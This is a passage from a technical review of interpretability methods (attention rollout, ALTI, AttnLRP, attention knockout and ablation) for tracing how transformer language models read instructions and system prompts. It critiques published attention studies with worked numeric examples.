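The measured curves were often U-shaped, with the most influence at the start and end of the prompt. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute this to the causal mask pulling influence towards the start while the residual stream and position encodings that favour nearby tokens hold it at the end. The size of the correction varies. In the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, on prompts of 2,048 tokens, the half-and-half mix did almost as well as measured weights, with a distance of 0.15 compared with 0.14.

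Good agreement here doesn't show that rollout can trace a particular instruction. Five of the models use ALiBi, a fixed penalty on the attention scores of distant tokens. For these models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed every part of the scores that depends on the text, keeping only the mask and the penalty. The predictions still came within 0.02 to 0.15 of the measured curves on their main text collection. So the average influence of a position can be largely independent of the text at that position.

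### ALTI: tracing vectors instead of weights

Even correct mixing weights do not account for what the heads copy. ALTI, a 2022 method, extends norm weighting to several layers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes ALTI and its successor, ALTI-Logit.

ALTI first splits the stream after the attention part into one vector $c_{ij}$ per token. This is the vector whose length norm weighting measures for a whole layer. The position's old stream goes into its own vector $c_{ii}$. The vectors add up to the new stream $y_i$, and the score of token $j$ depends on how much smaller $y_i$ would be without its vector:

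$$s_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - c_{ij}\|_1\big), \qquad C_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_k s_{ik}}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If three tokens contribute (3, 1), (0, 2) and (−1, 0), the new stream is (2, 3), which has size 5. Removing either of the first two vectors reduces the size to 3, and removing the last one increases it to 6. The scores are 2, 2 and 0, so the first two tokens get half each, although the first vector is twice the size of the second. Part of the first vector cancels against the last one, which weighting each token by its own norm would not account for.

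ALTI then uses the matrices $C$ in place of the mixed attention matrices and multiplies them across layers, as in rollout. It needs no separate assumption about the mixing weight, because the same score measures the contributions of the old stream and the other vectors. But in a decoder, the first row of $C$ is still [1, 0, 0, …], so the first token can still absorb mass. The rate depends on how much that token contributes, which is little if it is a sink with a very short value vector.

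ALTI alone isn't tied to any particular output, so ALTI-Logit starts from a logit, the score of one vocabulary entry before the model turns scores into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the logit splits into one term for each attention part and one for each feed-forward part. ALTI-Logit breaks each attention term down by the positions it came from, then uses the ALTI matrices of the layers below to trace those contributions back to the prompt.

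It doesn't trace the feed-forward terms any further. If the feed-forward part of layer 20 raises the logit of "orange" because the stream contains the request for "fruit", the analysis attributes this step entirely to that layer and not to the word "fruit".

A more serious limitation for instructions is that ALTI-Logit takes the attention weights as given and explains only what moved through them. In the invented mechanism described earlier, layer 10 brings the request for "fruit" to the colon, and a head in layer 15 uses the request in its query to find and copy "orange". ALTI-Logit would credit layer 15 and trace its contribution to the record, but it would give the instruction no credit for determining where the head attended. The path method of Bigoulaeva and colleagues also treats the network as locally linear.

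### AttnLRP: passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit as well but works backwards through every operation of the network. Each number in the network receives a relevance score, which it hands down to the numbers that produced it. In principle, the scores in each layer add up to the logit. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended the method to cover the choice of attention weights. Its rules, as Arras and colleagues describe them, are as follows:

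1. In a linear step, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed. If an output of 4 consists of 3 from one input and 1 from another, they get three quarters and one quarter.
2. In the feed-forward part, relevance passes unchanged through the non-linear function of each neuron and follows the linear rule on both sides of it.
3. Where the network rescales the stream to a standard length, the rule treats the scaling factor as a constant.
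4. Where the network multiplies an attention weight by a value vector, each of them gets half of the relevance. Earlier versions of LRP gave everything to the value.
5. The half that belongs to the attention weights goes back through softmax to the scores, and from there to the queries and keys.

For the softmax step, AttnLRP multiplies each score by its gradient. Writing $R_j$ for the relevance of attention weight $a_j$, the relevance of score $s_k$ works out as

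$$R(s_k) = s_k\Big(R_k - a_k \sum_j R_j\Big)$$

A score gains relevance if its weight had more than its proportional share. This step doesn't preserve the total exactly.

In the invented mechanism, half of the relevance at the layer 15 head now goes to its attention weights. Some of that half reaches the query at the colon, follows the colon's stream down to layer 10 and ends up at "fruit". AttnLRP can therefore give an instruction credit for directing attention, which ALTI-Logit can't. AttnLRP also traces relevance through the feed-forward part, but only by assuming that each neuron's non-linear function needs no explanation of its own. For example, if a neuron fires only when two conditions both hold, AttnLRP divides the neuron's relevance among its inputs.

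Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP gave more faithful explanations than existing methods on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and image models, and that it needed about as much computation as one backward pass.

Later work has questioned AttnLRP's rules. Giving each factor half of the relevance makes the result depend on how the factors are grouped. In a product of three numbers, $c$ gets half of the relevance if the product is computed as $(ab)c$, but a quarter if it is computed as $a(bc)$. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that AttnLRP's product rules have this kind of defect and confirms it in linear attention layers, which work without softmax. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions lose some relevance on the way back to the input because they ignore the position encoding, and proposes rules that include it.

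### A test with a known answer

Arras and colleagues compared ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP on the task Abnar and Zuidema used. For each of 29,000 examples from natural text, they used each method to explain the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms, then checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. The table gives the share of successes among examples that the model predicted correctly.

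| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Plain gradient | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Random scores | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

The order of the methods reverses between the two model families, and Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why, since most of the models' components are similar. In example plots for the smaller Llama model, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to the beginning-of-text token as well as to the subject. A researcher who picks a method because it worked on GPT-2 may therefore get a much worse ranking on a newer model.

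An earlier version of the benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even when the verb belonged to another subject. ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 on GPT-2 small with the corrected labels, compared with about 0.60 by a related measure with the old ones.

### Ranking tokens and locating layers

Rollout and flow, computed from the last layer, give one score per input token. These scores rank the tokens but don't show which layer carried the instruction.

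Computing rollout separately for each layer doesn't help much, because the scores accumulate. In the three-token example, raw attention from Z to I falls from 0.10 in layer 1 to 0.05 in layer 2, while rollout rises from 0.05 to 0.1675. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that rollout on any opening stretch of the text can never fall from one layer to the next if earlier positions put at least as much of their attention on that stretch as later positions do. This condition held almost everywhere in their averaged data. Rollout on a system prompt will therefore usually peak in the last layer, whatever the model does with the prompt. Plain ALTI matrices tend to accumulate in the same way.

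ALTI-Logit assigns credit to layers by splitting the logit into what each layer added at the answer position. It can identify the layer that writes "orange", but an earlier layer that only supplies information for that step may add nothing to the logit directly.

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents a related approach that preserves more of the path. The software starts at the prediction and works down through the layers, keeping only the attention links and feed-forward parts whose contribution exceeds a threshold. The resulting graph shows which positions passed information to which others in each layer, including relays. In one example, OPT-125m completes the end date of a war that began in 1732, and the graph leads to a feed-forward part in layer 10 that promotes numbers above 32. Tufanov and colleagues report that the method is about 100 times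 faster than typical activation patching. It uses ALTI-type contribution scores, so it has the same problem with queries.

AttnLRP gives a relevance score to every position in every layer, and changes in these scores between layers can suggest which layer moves information between positions. Just below the final prediction, all relevance is at the colon. If a large amount appears at "fruit" only below layer 10, the attention heads in layer 10 probably moved information from "fruit" to a later position. If, going down the layers, relevance stays at "Answer" for several layers before it reaches "fruit", then "Answer" may relay information from "fruit" to the colon.

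Arras and colleagues, however, tested only the scores of input tokens, for which they could define a right answer. A method that ranks the subject of a sentence first may still identify the wrong layer for the transfer, especially when its result depends on how it divides relevance between an attention weight and a value. To check that the colon gets the request in layer 10, a researcher has to block that connection and see whether the model still answers "orange".

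## What attention profiles have shown about instructions

Most studies that measure attention to instructions compare it between two prompts, two versions of a model, or successful and failed answers, to see whether the difference could explain the model's behaviour. They do not include a causal test of that explanation.

### Adding an instruction to a sentence

In *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared three families of open models to examine how training on instructions changes attention. LLaMA was trained only to predict text. Alpaca and Vicuna are LLaMA models trained further, Alpaca on 52,000 instructions with replies written by GPT-3, and Vicuna on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. All three families are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of interest for its design.

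Gao and colleagues gave the models about 150 sentences from English science articles, averaging ten words each. They presented each sentence on its own and after a prefix, either "Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:". They then averaged the heads of each layer and measured how much the prefix changed the attention between the words of the sentence. In the shallow layers, this attention changed considerably in all three families. In the deeper layers, the change shrank in LLaMA but grew in Alpaca and Vicuna. They conclude that LLaMA already reacts to instructions, and that instruction training strengthens this reaction in the deeper layers, where it may help the model produce a suitable reply.

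Gao and colleagues kept only the weights between words of the original sentence and rescaled them to sum to 1, so these curves don't show attention to the instruction. Suppose a word attends to two earlier words in its sentence with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. With the prefix, its weights are 0.9 on the instruction and 0.02 and 0.08 on the same two words. Rescaling returns the last two weights to 0.2 and 0.8, so the measured change is zero even though most of the attention has moved to the instruction.

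The opposite can also happen if the rescaling came after the averaging. Suppose one head attends only to the first word of a sentence and another only to the second, so the average attention is 0.5 on each word. If the prefix draws 0.9 of the first head's attention and none of the second's, the averages become 0.05 and 0.5, or 0.09 and 0.91 after rescaling. The measured change is large, although neither head has changed how it divides its attention within the sentence.

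The measure itself is also uncertain. Gao and colleagues call it the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the formula they print is a symmetrised Kullback-Leibler sum:

$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A_i \,\|\, B_i) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(B_i \,\|\, A_i)\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the attention weights of word $i$ in the two conditions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence instead compares each set of weights with the average of the two, and it can't exceed about 0.69 per word. The printed sum has no upper limit and is very sensitive to tiny weights. If the weights change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.99, 0.01), the printed formula gives 1.13 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.19. If they change to (0.9999, 0.0001), the values are 2.30 and 0.22. If the code follows the printed formula, a few near-zero weights could account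 for much of the change measured in a layer.

To decide which changes count as large, Gao and colleagues used the divergence between two versions of Vicuna 13B as a reference. The versions share their training data and strategy, with minor differences in separators and loss computation. But this reference compares two models on the same text, whereas the instruction test compares one model on two texts, and adding almost any text might produce a larger divergence than the reference. They chose the 13B pair over the 7B pair because its divergence was lower and varied less, which they describe as stricter. That holds for claims that an effect is small, but a lower reference makes it easier to claim that an effect is large.

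A more informative control used five random words as the prefix: "Cigarette first steel convenience champion." With this prefix, attention in Alpaca and Vicuna changed no more than in LLaMA in most layers, so the extra change that instructions produce in their deep layers is not a reaction to just any text in front of the sentence. The control doesn't settle what happens in the shallow layers, because Gao and colleagues describe it as a comparison between tuned and untuned models, not between random words and instructions in the same model.

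The result shows only that, in 7B and 13B models of this family, instruction training made deep-layer attention within a sentence depend more on a preceding request. This would be expected if the sentence's words absorb the request and can act as relay tokens, but the study didn't test whether later positions read it from them. The random words were also neither fluent nor a request, so the tuned models may simply be reacting to fluent, conversational English. A fluent prefix that isn't a request, such as "A German newspaper printed this sentence:", could separate the two explanations.

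### Small shifts in total attention

Other researchers have tried to explain better instruction-following by a rise in attention, summed or averaged over all layers. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Task-Agnostic Prefix Prompt for Instruction Following*, Ye, Hwang and colleagues (2023) found that many models performed better when the prompt opened with eight worked examples from unrelated tasks, each with an instruction, an input and the right output. They suspected that the examples help a model focus on the new instruction.

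To check this, they measured attention in OPT-6.7B, an open model without instruction training, on 500 prompts from five text-generation tasks. They divided the attention per instruction token by the attention per input token:

$$r = \frac{\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{\ell,h}\sum_{j \in I} a^{\ell h}_{oj}}{\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\ell,h}\sum_{j \in X} a^{\ell h}_{oj}}$$

where $I$ is the set of instruction tokens, $X$ the set of input tokens and $o$ the first output token. The examples raised this ratio from 0.6172 to 0.6758. Ye and colleagues report an average increase of 10.39%, but the two means differ by only 9.5%, perhaps because they averaged the increases of individual tasks or prompts. Even with the examples, an instruction token received about a third less attention than an input token.

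The ratio can rise even when the instruction receives less attention. If the examples reduce the attention per token from 0.0010 to 0.0006 for the instruction and from 0.0016 to 0.0008 for the input, the ratio rises from 0.63 to 0.75. As written, the formula also measures attention one position too late, because attention at the first output token helps to predict the second. The data therefore show only that attention to the instruction rose relative to attention to the input, at an unknown depth in the model.

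This shift may be a response to the repeated layout of the examples, unrelated to the better performance. Examples from a separate experiment by Ye and colleagues could test this. They replaced the instructions in the examples with random text but kept the layout. With these examples, the largest GPT-3 model averaged 31.18 over 12 tasks, compared with 44.24 with intact examples and 29.66 without examples. If the random version raised the attention ratio in OPT as much as the intact one, attention to the instruction would be a poor explanation for the gain. Ye and colleagues call their attention analysis preliminary.

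Attention shifted even less after training with HIPO, a method from Chen and colleagues. HIPO rewards a model for serving the user but adds a penalty while average compliance with system prompts is below a threshold, set at 0.7. They trained five open models with it and examined attention in one, Qwen3-1.7B, where attention on the system prompt rose by only half a percentage point. On the 200 test prompts, that model's compliance score rose from 0.575 to 0.711 and its score for serving the user rose from 0.302 to 0.526, both as judged by another language model.

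Chen and colleagues call the shift statistically significant. They give confidence intervals for the behavioural scores, but no interval or test for the attention values. The details about head selection and the first token are also missing from their appendix. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), which measures attention to images, sets attention to the first token to zero and describes this as common practice.

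Chen and colleagues found that, after the training, a selected group of heads in one small model gave the system prompt slightly more weight at the answer position. Their average over all layers doesn't show where this happened. These measurements don't support their much stronger conclusion that the analysis offers a "rigorous, mechanistic foundation" for deploying language models in complex applications. They themselves caution that attention weights aren't strict causal proof.

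A change in how replies begin could produce such a shift. In both pairs of sample replies from Chen and colleagues, the original model writes out its planning, with phrases such as "Okay, the user wants", while the trained model greets the user and answers directly. The model predicts the start of the reply from the answer position, so a different opening could change attention there without changing how much priority the model gives system prompts.

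Two further measurements could have tested the link to compliance. Chen and colleagues also trained one version of Qwen3-1.7B only for compliance, which scored 0.745 on compliance, and another only for serving the user, whose compliance score fell to 0.517. If attention to the system prompt drives compliance, it should be higher in the compliance-only version and lower in the other. About half of the prompts also contain a conflict between the system prompt and the user's request. If the shift in attention reflects priority, it should be larger in these prompts than in the rest.

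### High attention with little effect

Before the training, Qwen3-1.7B already gave the system prompt 0.82 of the measured attention, but its compliance score was only 0.575. *RAVE* (Leng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why high attention on a system prompt may mean little. It tracked two models that process images and text, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as they wrote their answers, and measured their attention to the system prompt, the image, the question and the part of the answer already written.

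Qwen2.5-VL used its default system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", which contains almost no information about the task. In a mathematical example, this prompt kept a noticeable share of the attention while the image's share fell. Leng and colleagues compare this to an attention sink. Their four shares add up to 1, so one of them must include the first token of the context, presumably the system prompt's share. Much of that share may have gone to the first token alone.

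This was a single example, in which the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit, so the share may not be typical. But it shows that a system prompt can attract attention without containing an important instruction. For HIPO, a control with neutral text would show how much of the 0.82 depends on the system prompt's instructions.

A model may also attend to an instruction as a whole but miss the words that matter. *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that classify items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. An encoder compresses a paper and its neighbours into a few vectors, called graph tokens, and the prompt combines these with a written instruction.

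Zhang and colleagues changed this instruction in several ways. In one, called relabelling, they replaced the list of categories with new names. In another, called reversing, they asked for the least probable category instead of the right one. For these two changes, they measured how much attention the output tokens gave to the graph tokens, the instruction tokens and the key tokens that distinguished the new instruction from the original, such as "least probable".

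Two of the models divided their attention differently. LLaGA gave the most attention to the instruction tokens and the least to the key tokens. GraphGPT gave the key tokens a comparable amount under relabelling and even more under reversing. Their behaviour differed too, as these results on the citation data named Cora show:

| Measure | LLaGA (Cora) | GraphGPT (Cora-70 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the original instruction | 87.45% | 18.66% |
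| Correct with new category names | 5.74% | 30.26% |
| Avoided the original answer when asked for the least probable category | 1.73% | 74.51% |

The last row covers only papers that the model had previously classified correctly. LLaGA repeated its original answer for about 98% of them. LLaGA is therefore a clear case of a model that gives most of its attention to an instruction but hardly ever follows it.

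The evidence that GraphGPT's attention to the key tokens helped it adapt is much weaker. In the reversing test, any reply other than the original answer counts as a success, even a meaningless one. GraphGPT's prompts also include the text of the paper, while LLaGA relies on graph tokens alone. This difference in prompts could explain both the attention and the behaviour.

A comparison within one model would avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues further trained LLaGA on reworded and relabelled instructions, which raised its relabelling score from 5.74% to 90.54% but left its reversing score at about 1%. If attention to the key tokens matters, that attention should rise after this training for relabelled instructions but not for reversed ones.

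### Successful and failed answers

Comparing a model's successes with its failures also keeps the architecture constant. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) examines why models sometimes follow instructions less well when they reason before answering. Each model answers every prompt both directly and after reasoning, and the paper measures average attention to the tokens that state constraints, such as a word limit, at each output step. In the published traces of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, reasoning flattened the attention to constraints. Where reasoning made performance worse, this attention was generally lower while the model wrote its answer.

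Part of this drop may come from length, since the prompt's share of attention tends to shrink as the output grows. Longer reasoning could therefore both lower attention to constraints and leave more room for errors, without the lower attention causing the errors. Comparing failures with successes after reasoning of the same length would control for length.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found the opposite relation. They took tasks a model had already solved and derived constraints from its successful answer, such as its method or length. They then added five of these constraints to the task and ran the model again. Performance fell, even though the earlier answer already met all five. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 86.5% of its previously solved mathematical tasks with the constraints, compared with 92.7% when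 they lengthened the original instruction by the same amount without adding constraints.

Attention to the constraints was higher in the failed cases than in the successful ones. Qi and colleagues suggest that excessive focus on the constraints may cause the failures. But a model may also attend more to the constraints because it finds the task hard, in which case the attention would be a result of the difficulty and not the cause of the failure. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task would test this, though even that could not establish which came first.

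The two results are compatible because they measure different failures. *When Thinking Fails* counts broken constraints, while Qi and colleagues count wrong solutions. A model could give the constraints too little attention to obey them, or so much that it makes mistakes in the task itself. A developer therefore can't tell from the amount of attention alone whether the model needs to attend more to its instructions.

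### Results for individual layers

Few of these measurements can help locate the layers that carry an instruction. *LayerCake* (2025) plots attention in all 32 layers as a model answers "Baseball" to a question about the most popular sport in Japan. In the early layers, punctuation and the start marker receive much of the attention. Content words such as "sport" and "Japan" dominate in the middle layers, and function words such as "what" receive little attention in any layer.

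If instructions followed the same pattern, the middle layers would be the natural place to look for a direct read. But the evidence comes from one short question, whose words serve as both instruction and content. The early peak also depends on counting the start marker as punctuation, so it may be mostly an attention sink. The word "what" may still matter despite receiving little attention, because later words could act as relay tokens for it.

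Leng and colleagues also plotted attention in every layer for an example where the two models had to read text from an image. As the answer grew, attention moved from the image to the answer throughout the depth of both models. They attribute the shift to the stage of the answer rather than to particular layers. A profile from the answer position may therefore look quite different from one taken fifty tokens later, even for the same prompt and model.

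Zhang and colleagues averaged attention within the first three, middle three and last three layers, and found attention to the graph tokens in all three groups. The models therefore don't stop attending to these tokens at an early layer, but the averages would not show a narrow peak in the layers between these groups.

The studies also differ in which attention they measured:

| Study | Attention from | Attention to | Layers |
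|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Words of a sentence | Words of the same sentence | Separate, or in quarters for models of different depth |
| Ye and colleagues | First output token | Instruction, relative to input | Summed |
| Chen and colleagues | Answer position | System prompt and user's message | Averaged |
| *When Thinking Fails* | Each output token | Constraints | Averaged for the traces |
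| Zhang and colleagues | Output tokens | Graph, instruction and key tokens | Three groups of three |
| Leng and colleagues | Each answer token | System prompt, image, question and answer | Averaged and separate |
| *LayerCake* | First predicted token | Every input token | Separate |

A peak in one of these studies can't confirm a peak in another. Only Gao and colleagues compared an instruction with meaningless text, and they left out attention to the instruction itself. Leng and colleagues plotted attention to a system prompt layer by layer, but that prompt contained almost no instruction. None of the seven studies measured each layer's attention from the answer position to a meaningful system prompt and compared it with attention to neutral text of the same length.

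## How blocking and ablation tests work

An attention profile might suggest that layer 10 brings the request for "fruit" to the colon. To test this, a researcher can stop layer 10 from doing so and check whether the model still answers "orange". Attention knockout blocks particular attention links, and ablation replaces the whole output of a head or layer. Both methods can miss a layer that matters or cause damage unrelated to the instruction.

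### Attention knockout step by step

Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout in 2023 to study how models recall facts. It involves two runs on the same prompt:

1. Run the model normally and record the probability of the right answer.
2. Choose which positions to block (such as the colon), which tokens they may not attend to (such as the instruction) and in which layers.
3. Run the model again. In the chosen layers, set the score $s_{ij}$ of every blocked pair to minus infinity before the softmax, as the decoder's mask does for later positions.
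4. Let the softmax rescale the other weights so that they sum to 1, and compute the rest of the network as usual.
5. Compare the probability of the right answer in the two runs.

If a head at the answer position $n$ had an attention mass of $m$ on the blocked tokens, its remaining weights and the effect on the answer $y$ are

$$\tilde a_{nj} = \frac{a_{nj}}{1-m}, \qquad \Delta = \ln p_{\text{normal}}(y) - \ln p_{\text{blocked}}(y)$$

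A positive $\Delta$ means the model relied on the blocked links. In *How Do VLMs Fail?*, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026) computed $\Delta$ for each of the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images. They blocked attention from the answer position to the part of the image showing the relevant object.

The rescaling can distort the result of a knockout. In the earlier four-token example, a head gave "fruit" a weight of 0.81, "orange" 0.11, and "sigma" and "word" 0.04 each. Blocking "fruit" changes the other three weights to 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The head now attends about five times as strongly to "orange", which is the right answer, so the knockout could hide the loss of the request. Rescaling can also change the size of the head's output. The weights still sum to 1, but value vectors differ in length, so the output can shrink or grow. If most of the remaining weight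 falls on an attention sink, the head adds almost nothing. Gupta and colleagues argue, to the contrary, that rescaling preserves the scale of the output and changes only which tokens the head attends to.

The result also depends on the measure. If the probability of "orange" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, $\Delta$ is 0.41, but accuracy doesn't change because "orange" is still the most likely word. Log-probability is more sensitive, but it also falls if the model merely becomes more likely to begin with "The". The difference between the logits of "orange" and "sigma" avoids this problem by comparing only the two candidate answers.

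### Blocking one layer, a window or a whole stretch

A researcher can block one layer at a time, a sliding window of neighbouring layers, or every layer from some point onwards. The resulting curves can look very different for the same model.

Suppose a 12-layer model can bring an instruction to the answer position in layer 5 or in layer 8, and either one is enough. The right answer has a probability of 0.9 if at least one of these layers can read the instruction and 0.1 if neither can. The tests would give these results:

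| Layers blocked together | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|
| One layer | 0 for every layer |
| A window of three layers | 0 for every window |
| A window of five layers | 0.8 for the windows centred on layers 6 and 7, otherwise 0 |
| From layer $i$ to the last layer | 0.8 if $i$ is 5 or lower, otherwise 0 |
| From the first layer to layer $i$ | 0.8 if $i$ is 8 or higher, otherwise 0 |

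The single-layer curve measures what a layer contributes while all the others can still read the instruction, so it can be flat even when some layers read it. The five-layer window detects the effect, but its curve peaks at layers 6 and 7, which have no effect in this example. A windowed peak identifies a group of layers rather than the layer at the window's centre. Researchers should report the window's width and repeat the test with several widths.

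Cumulative curves show which ranges of layers are sufficient for reading the instruction. If blocking layers 6 to 12 has no effect, reading in layers 1 to 5 is sufficient, and if blocking layers 1 to 7 has no effect, reading in layers 8 to 12 is sufficient. Running the test in both directions brackets the two layers in this example, whereas either curve alone would suggest a single decisive layer.

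Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used both windows and cumulative blocking in *How Language Models Process Negation*. Their prompts include "An animal that is not an amphibian is", which models often complete with an amphibian. In the chosen layers, they let the last token attend only to itself and the first token. Blocking windows centred near layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B sharply reduced accuracy on such prompts. Blocking windows near layer 17 increased it, and blocking much later windows made little difference.

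The increase near layer 17 shows that some attention works against the right answer. A cumulative curve adds up such opposing effects, so a small total change could hide two large ones. For example, blocking from layer 12 onwards would remove both the helpful attention near layer 14 and the harmful attention near layer 17. Zhou and colleagues got their best cumulative result when they started blocking in the second half of the network, which raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%.

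Wide windows cut more links, so they are more likely to disturb unrelated processing. They also make an effect harder to locate. A large effect from blocking all 32 layers shows that the links matter, but not in which layers.

### Relay tokens and blocked answer positions

When a test blocks only the answer position from attending to the instruction, the tokens that relay information to that position can still attend to the instruction. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) explains in an appendix why a model can still answer a question after this kind of blocking. The study used Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 text layers, and yes/no questions about images, with the question placed either before or after the image.

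The knockout blocked attention from the answer position to the question in all 36 layers, but every other position could still attend to the question. In the question-last layout, the tokens between the question and the answer position include punctuation and the request to answer only yes or no. These tokens can all pass information from the question to the answer position, so the knockout measures only what direct attention to the question adds to these indirect routes.

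The table shows the changes in accuracy on 250 questions. Without blocking, accuracy was 0.576 with the question first and 0.588 with the question last.

| Tokens hidden from the answer position | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.004 | -0.056 |
| Image | -0.096 | 0.000 |
| Random text of the same size | +0.004 | -0.008 |

When the question came last, blocking it reduced the model's correct answers by a net 14 out of 250. Abhinandan and colleagues also tested whether the effect of blocking the question differed between the two layouts. The difference was 0.060, with a p-value of about 0.006. This direct test is better evidence that the layouts differ than a significant effect in one and a non-significant effect in the other.

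The accuracies are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing on balanced yes/no questions, so they have little room to fall. On the full benchmark, the same model answered 75% of questions correctly with the question first and 79% with the question last. The knockout might have a larger or smaller effect on questions the model can usually answer.

Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on the question when the image comes first and on the image when the question comes first. The question-first result has another possible explanation. In that layout, the image tokens can take in information from the question because they come after it, and the paper's measurements show that the question changes their internal states. Blocking the image could therefore cut off the question as well. The data show that reading the question directly had no measurable effect in this layout, but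 the question may still have influenced the answer through the image tokens.

To test for relays, a researcher can block every later position from attending to the instruction in layer $i$ and all layers after it. If this has no effect, layers before $i$ have already moved enough of the instruction to later tokens. If it has an effect but blocking only the answer position does not, the instruction probably reaches the answer position through relays. Blocking every later position in every layer comes close to deleting the instruction, so it can't identify which layers carry it. Abhinandan and colleagues tried a wider knockout that also cut the relay tokens, but the results were less clean, so they treat it only as supporting evidence.

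For longer outputs, the researcher also has to decide when to block. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates the stage in which a model processes its prompt from the stage in which it produces its output. It tests two robot-control models, OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, which turn camera images and a written task into movements. Blocking attention between text and image tokens during the first stage reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero on all four sets of tasks, even though the model could attend to both kinds of token while producing its movements. Blocking attention only during the output stage would not have revealed this dependence.

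### Replacing the output of a head or layer

Ablation is a broader intervention than knockout. It removes everything that a component writes, including information from the content tokens.

For a single layer, a researcher can give each head $h$ a switch $\xi_h$:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_h \left[\xi_h\, o_i^h + (1-\xi_h)\, r_i^h\right]$$

Here $o_i^h$ is what the head normally adds at position $i$, and $r_i^h$ is the replacement. Setting one switch to 0 ablates one head, and setting them all to 0 ablates the attention part of the layer. Ablating the whole layer requires replacing the feed-forward output too. It also matters whether the replacement happens only at the answer position or throughout the prompt. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) applies its switches at every position, which also removes the ablated head's contribution to relay tokens.

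The three usual replacements are zero, an average over many prompts and the output from another prompt. They answer different questions, as a simple example shows. Suppose a head adds the vector (5, 0.2) when the instruction requests "fruit" and (5, -0.2) when it requests "glyph". Only the second entry depends on the instruction. For a "fruit" prompt, the replacements have these effects:

| Replacement | Vector | What changes |
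|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | The constant 5 and the request both disappear |
| Mean | (5, 0) | Only the request disappears |
| Resampled from a "glyph" prompt | (5, -0.2) | The opposite request replaces the original |

Suppose a head always adds 5 to one entry of the residual stream. Later layers were trained with that constant present, so setting the head's output to zero can damage the model. Removing the constant also changes the length of the residual stream vector, which changes how much the next layer rescales every other entry. The answer may therefore become less likely even if no later layer uses the head's information about the instruction. Zeroing the entire residual stream at a position removes even more, including the token's own vector and everything earlier layers have written there.

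Mean ablation preserves the constant part of a head's output, but the mean may be a vector the model never produces. If a head's usual outputs are (3, 0) and (-3, 0), their mean is (0, 0), so mean ablation is the same as zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues replaced the states of an object's image tokens with the average over all image tokens in the same picture. They argue that this removes only information about the object and keeps the values within the range the model normally processes, though an average of many states may not resemble any one of them. They repeated the test with zero to see how much the choice of replacement affected the result.

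Resampling uses an output that the model produced in a different context, so it adds information as well as removing it. In the example, the probability of "orange" could fall because the head no longer supports "fruit" or because it now supports "glyph". Zhou and colleagues give this as a reason to restrict attention instead of inserting outputs from a prompt without the negation. Their restriction lets each head attend only to the first token and the current one, which together already receive 79.5% of the last token's attention in Llama 3.1 8B. This is probably a milder change than zeroing, at least for heads that already attend mostly to those tokens.

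The results of resampling also depend on which prompt the replacements come from. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts and averaged the effects because they differed widely between prompts.

### Redundant layers

The model that can read an instruction in either layer 5 or layer 8 shows how ablation can produce a false negative:

| Ablated layers | Probability of the right answer | Measured effect |
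|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | |
| Layer 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Layer 8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Layers 5 and 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A researcher who tests the two layers separately would conclude that neither carries the instruction. The separate effects add up to 0, while the joint effect is 0.8.

Shi and colleagues found a similar gap in $\pi_{0.5}$. On one set of robot tasks, blocking attention to the text in one layer at a time during the output stage left the success rate close to its normal 93.5%, but blocking it in all layers reduced the rate to 39.0%. Several layers may carry the same information, or each may contribute a small part. Testing pairs or growing groups of layers would help distinguish these cases.

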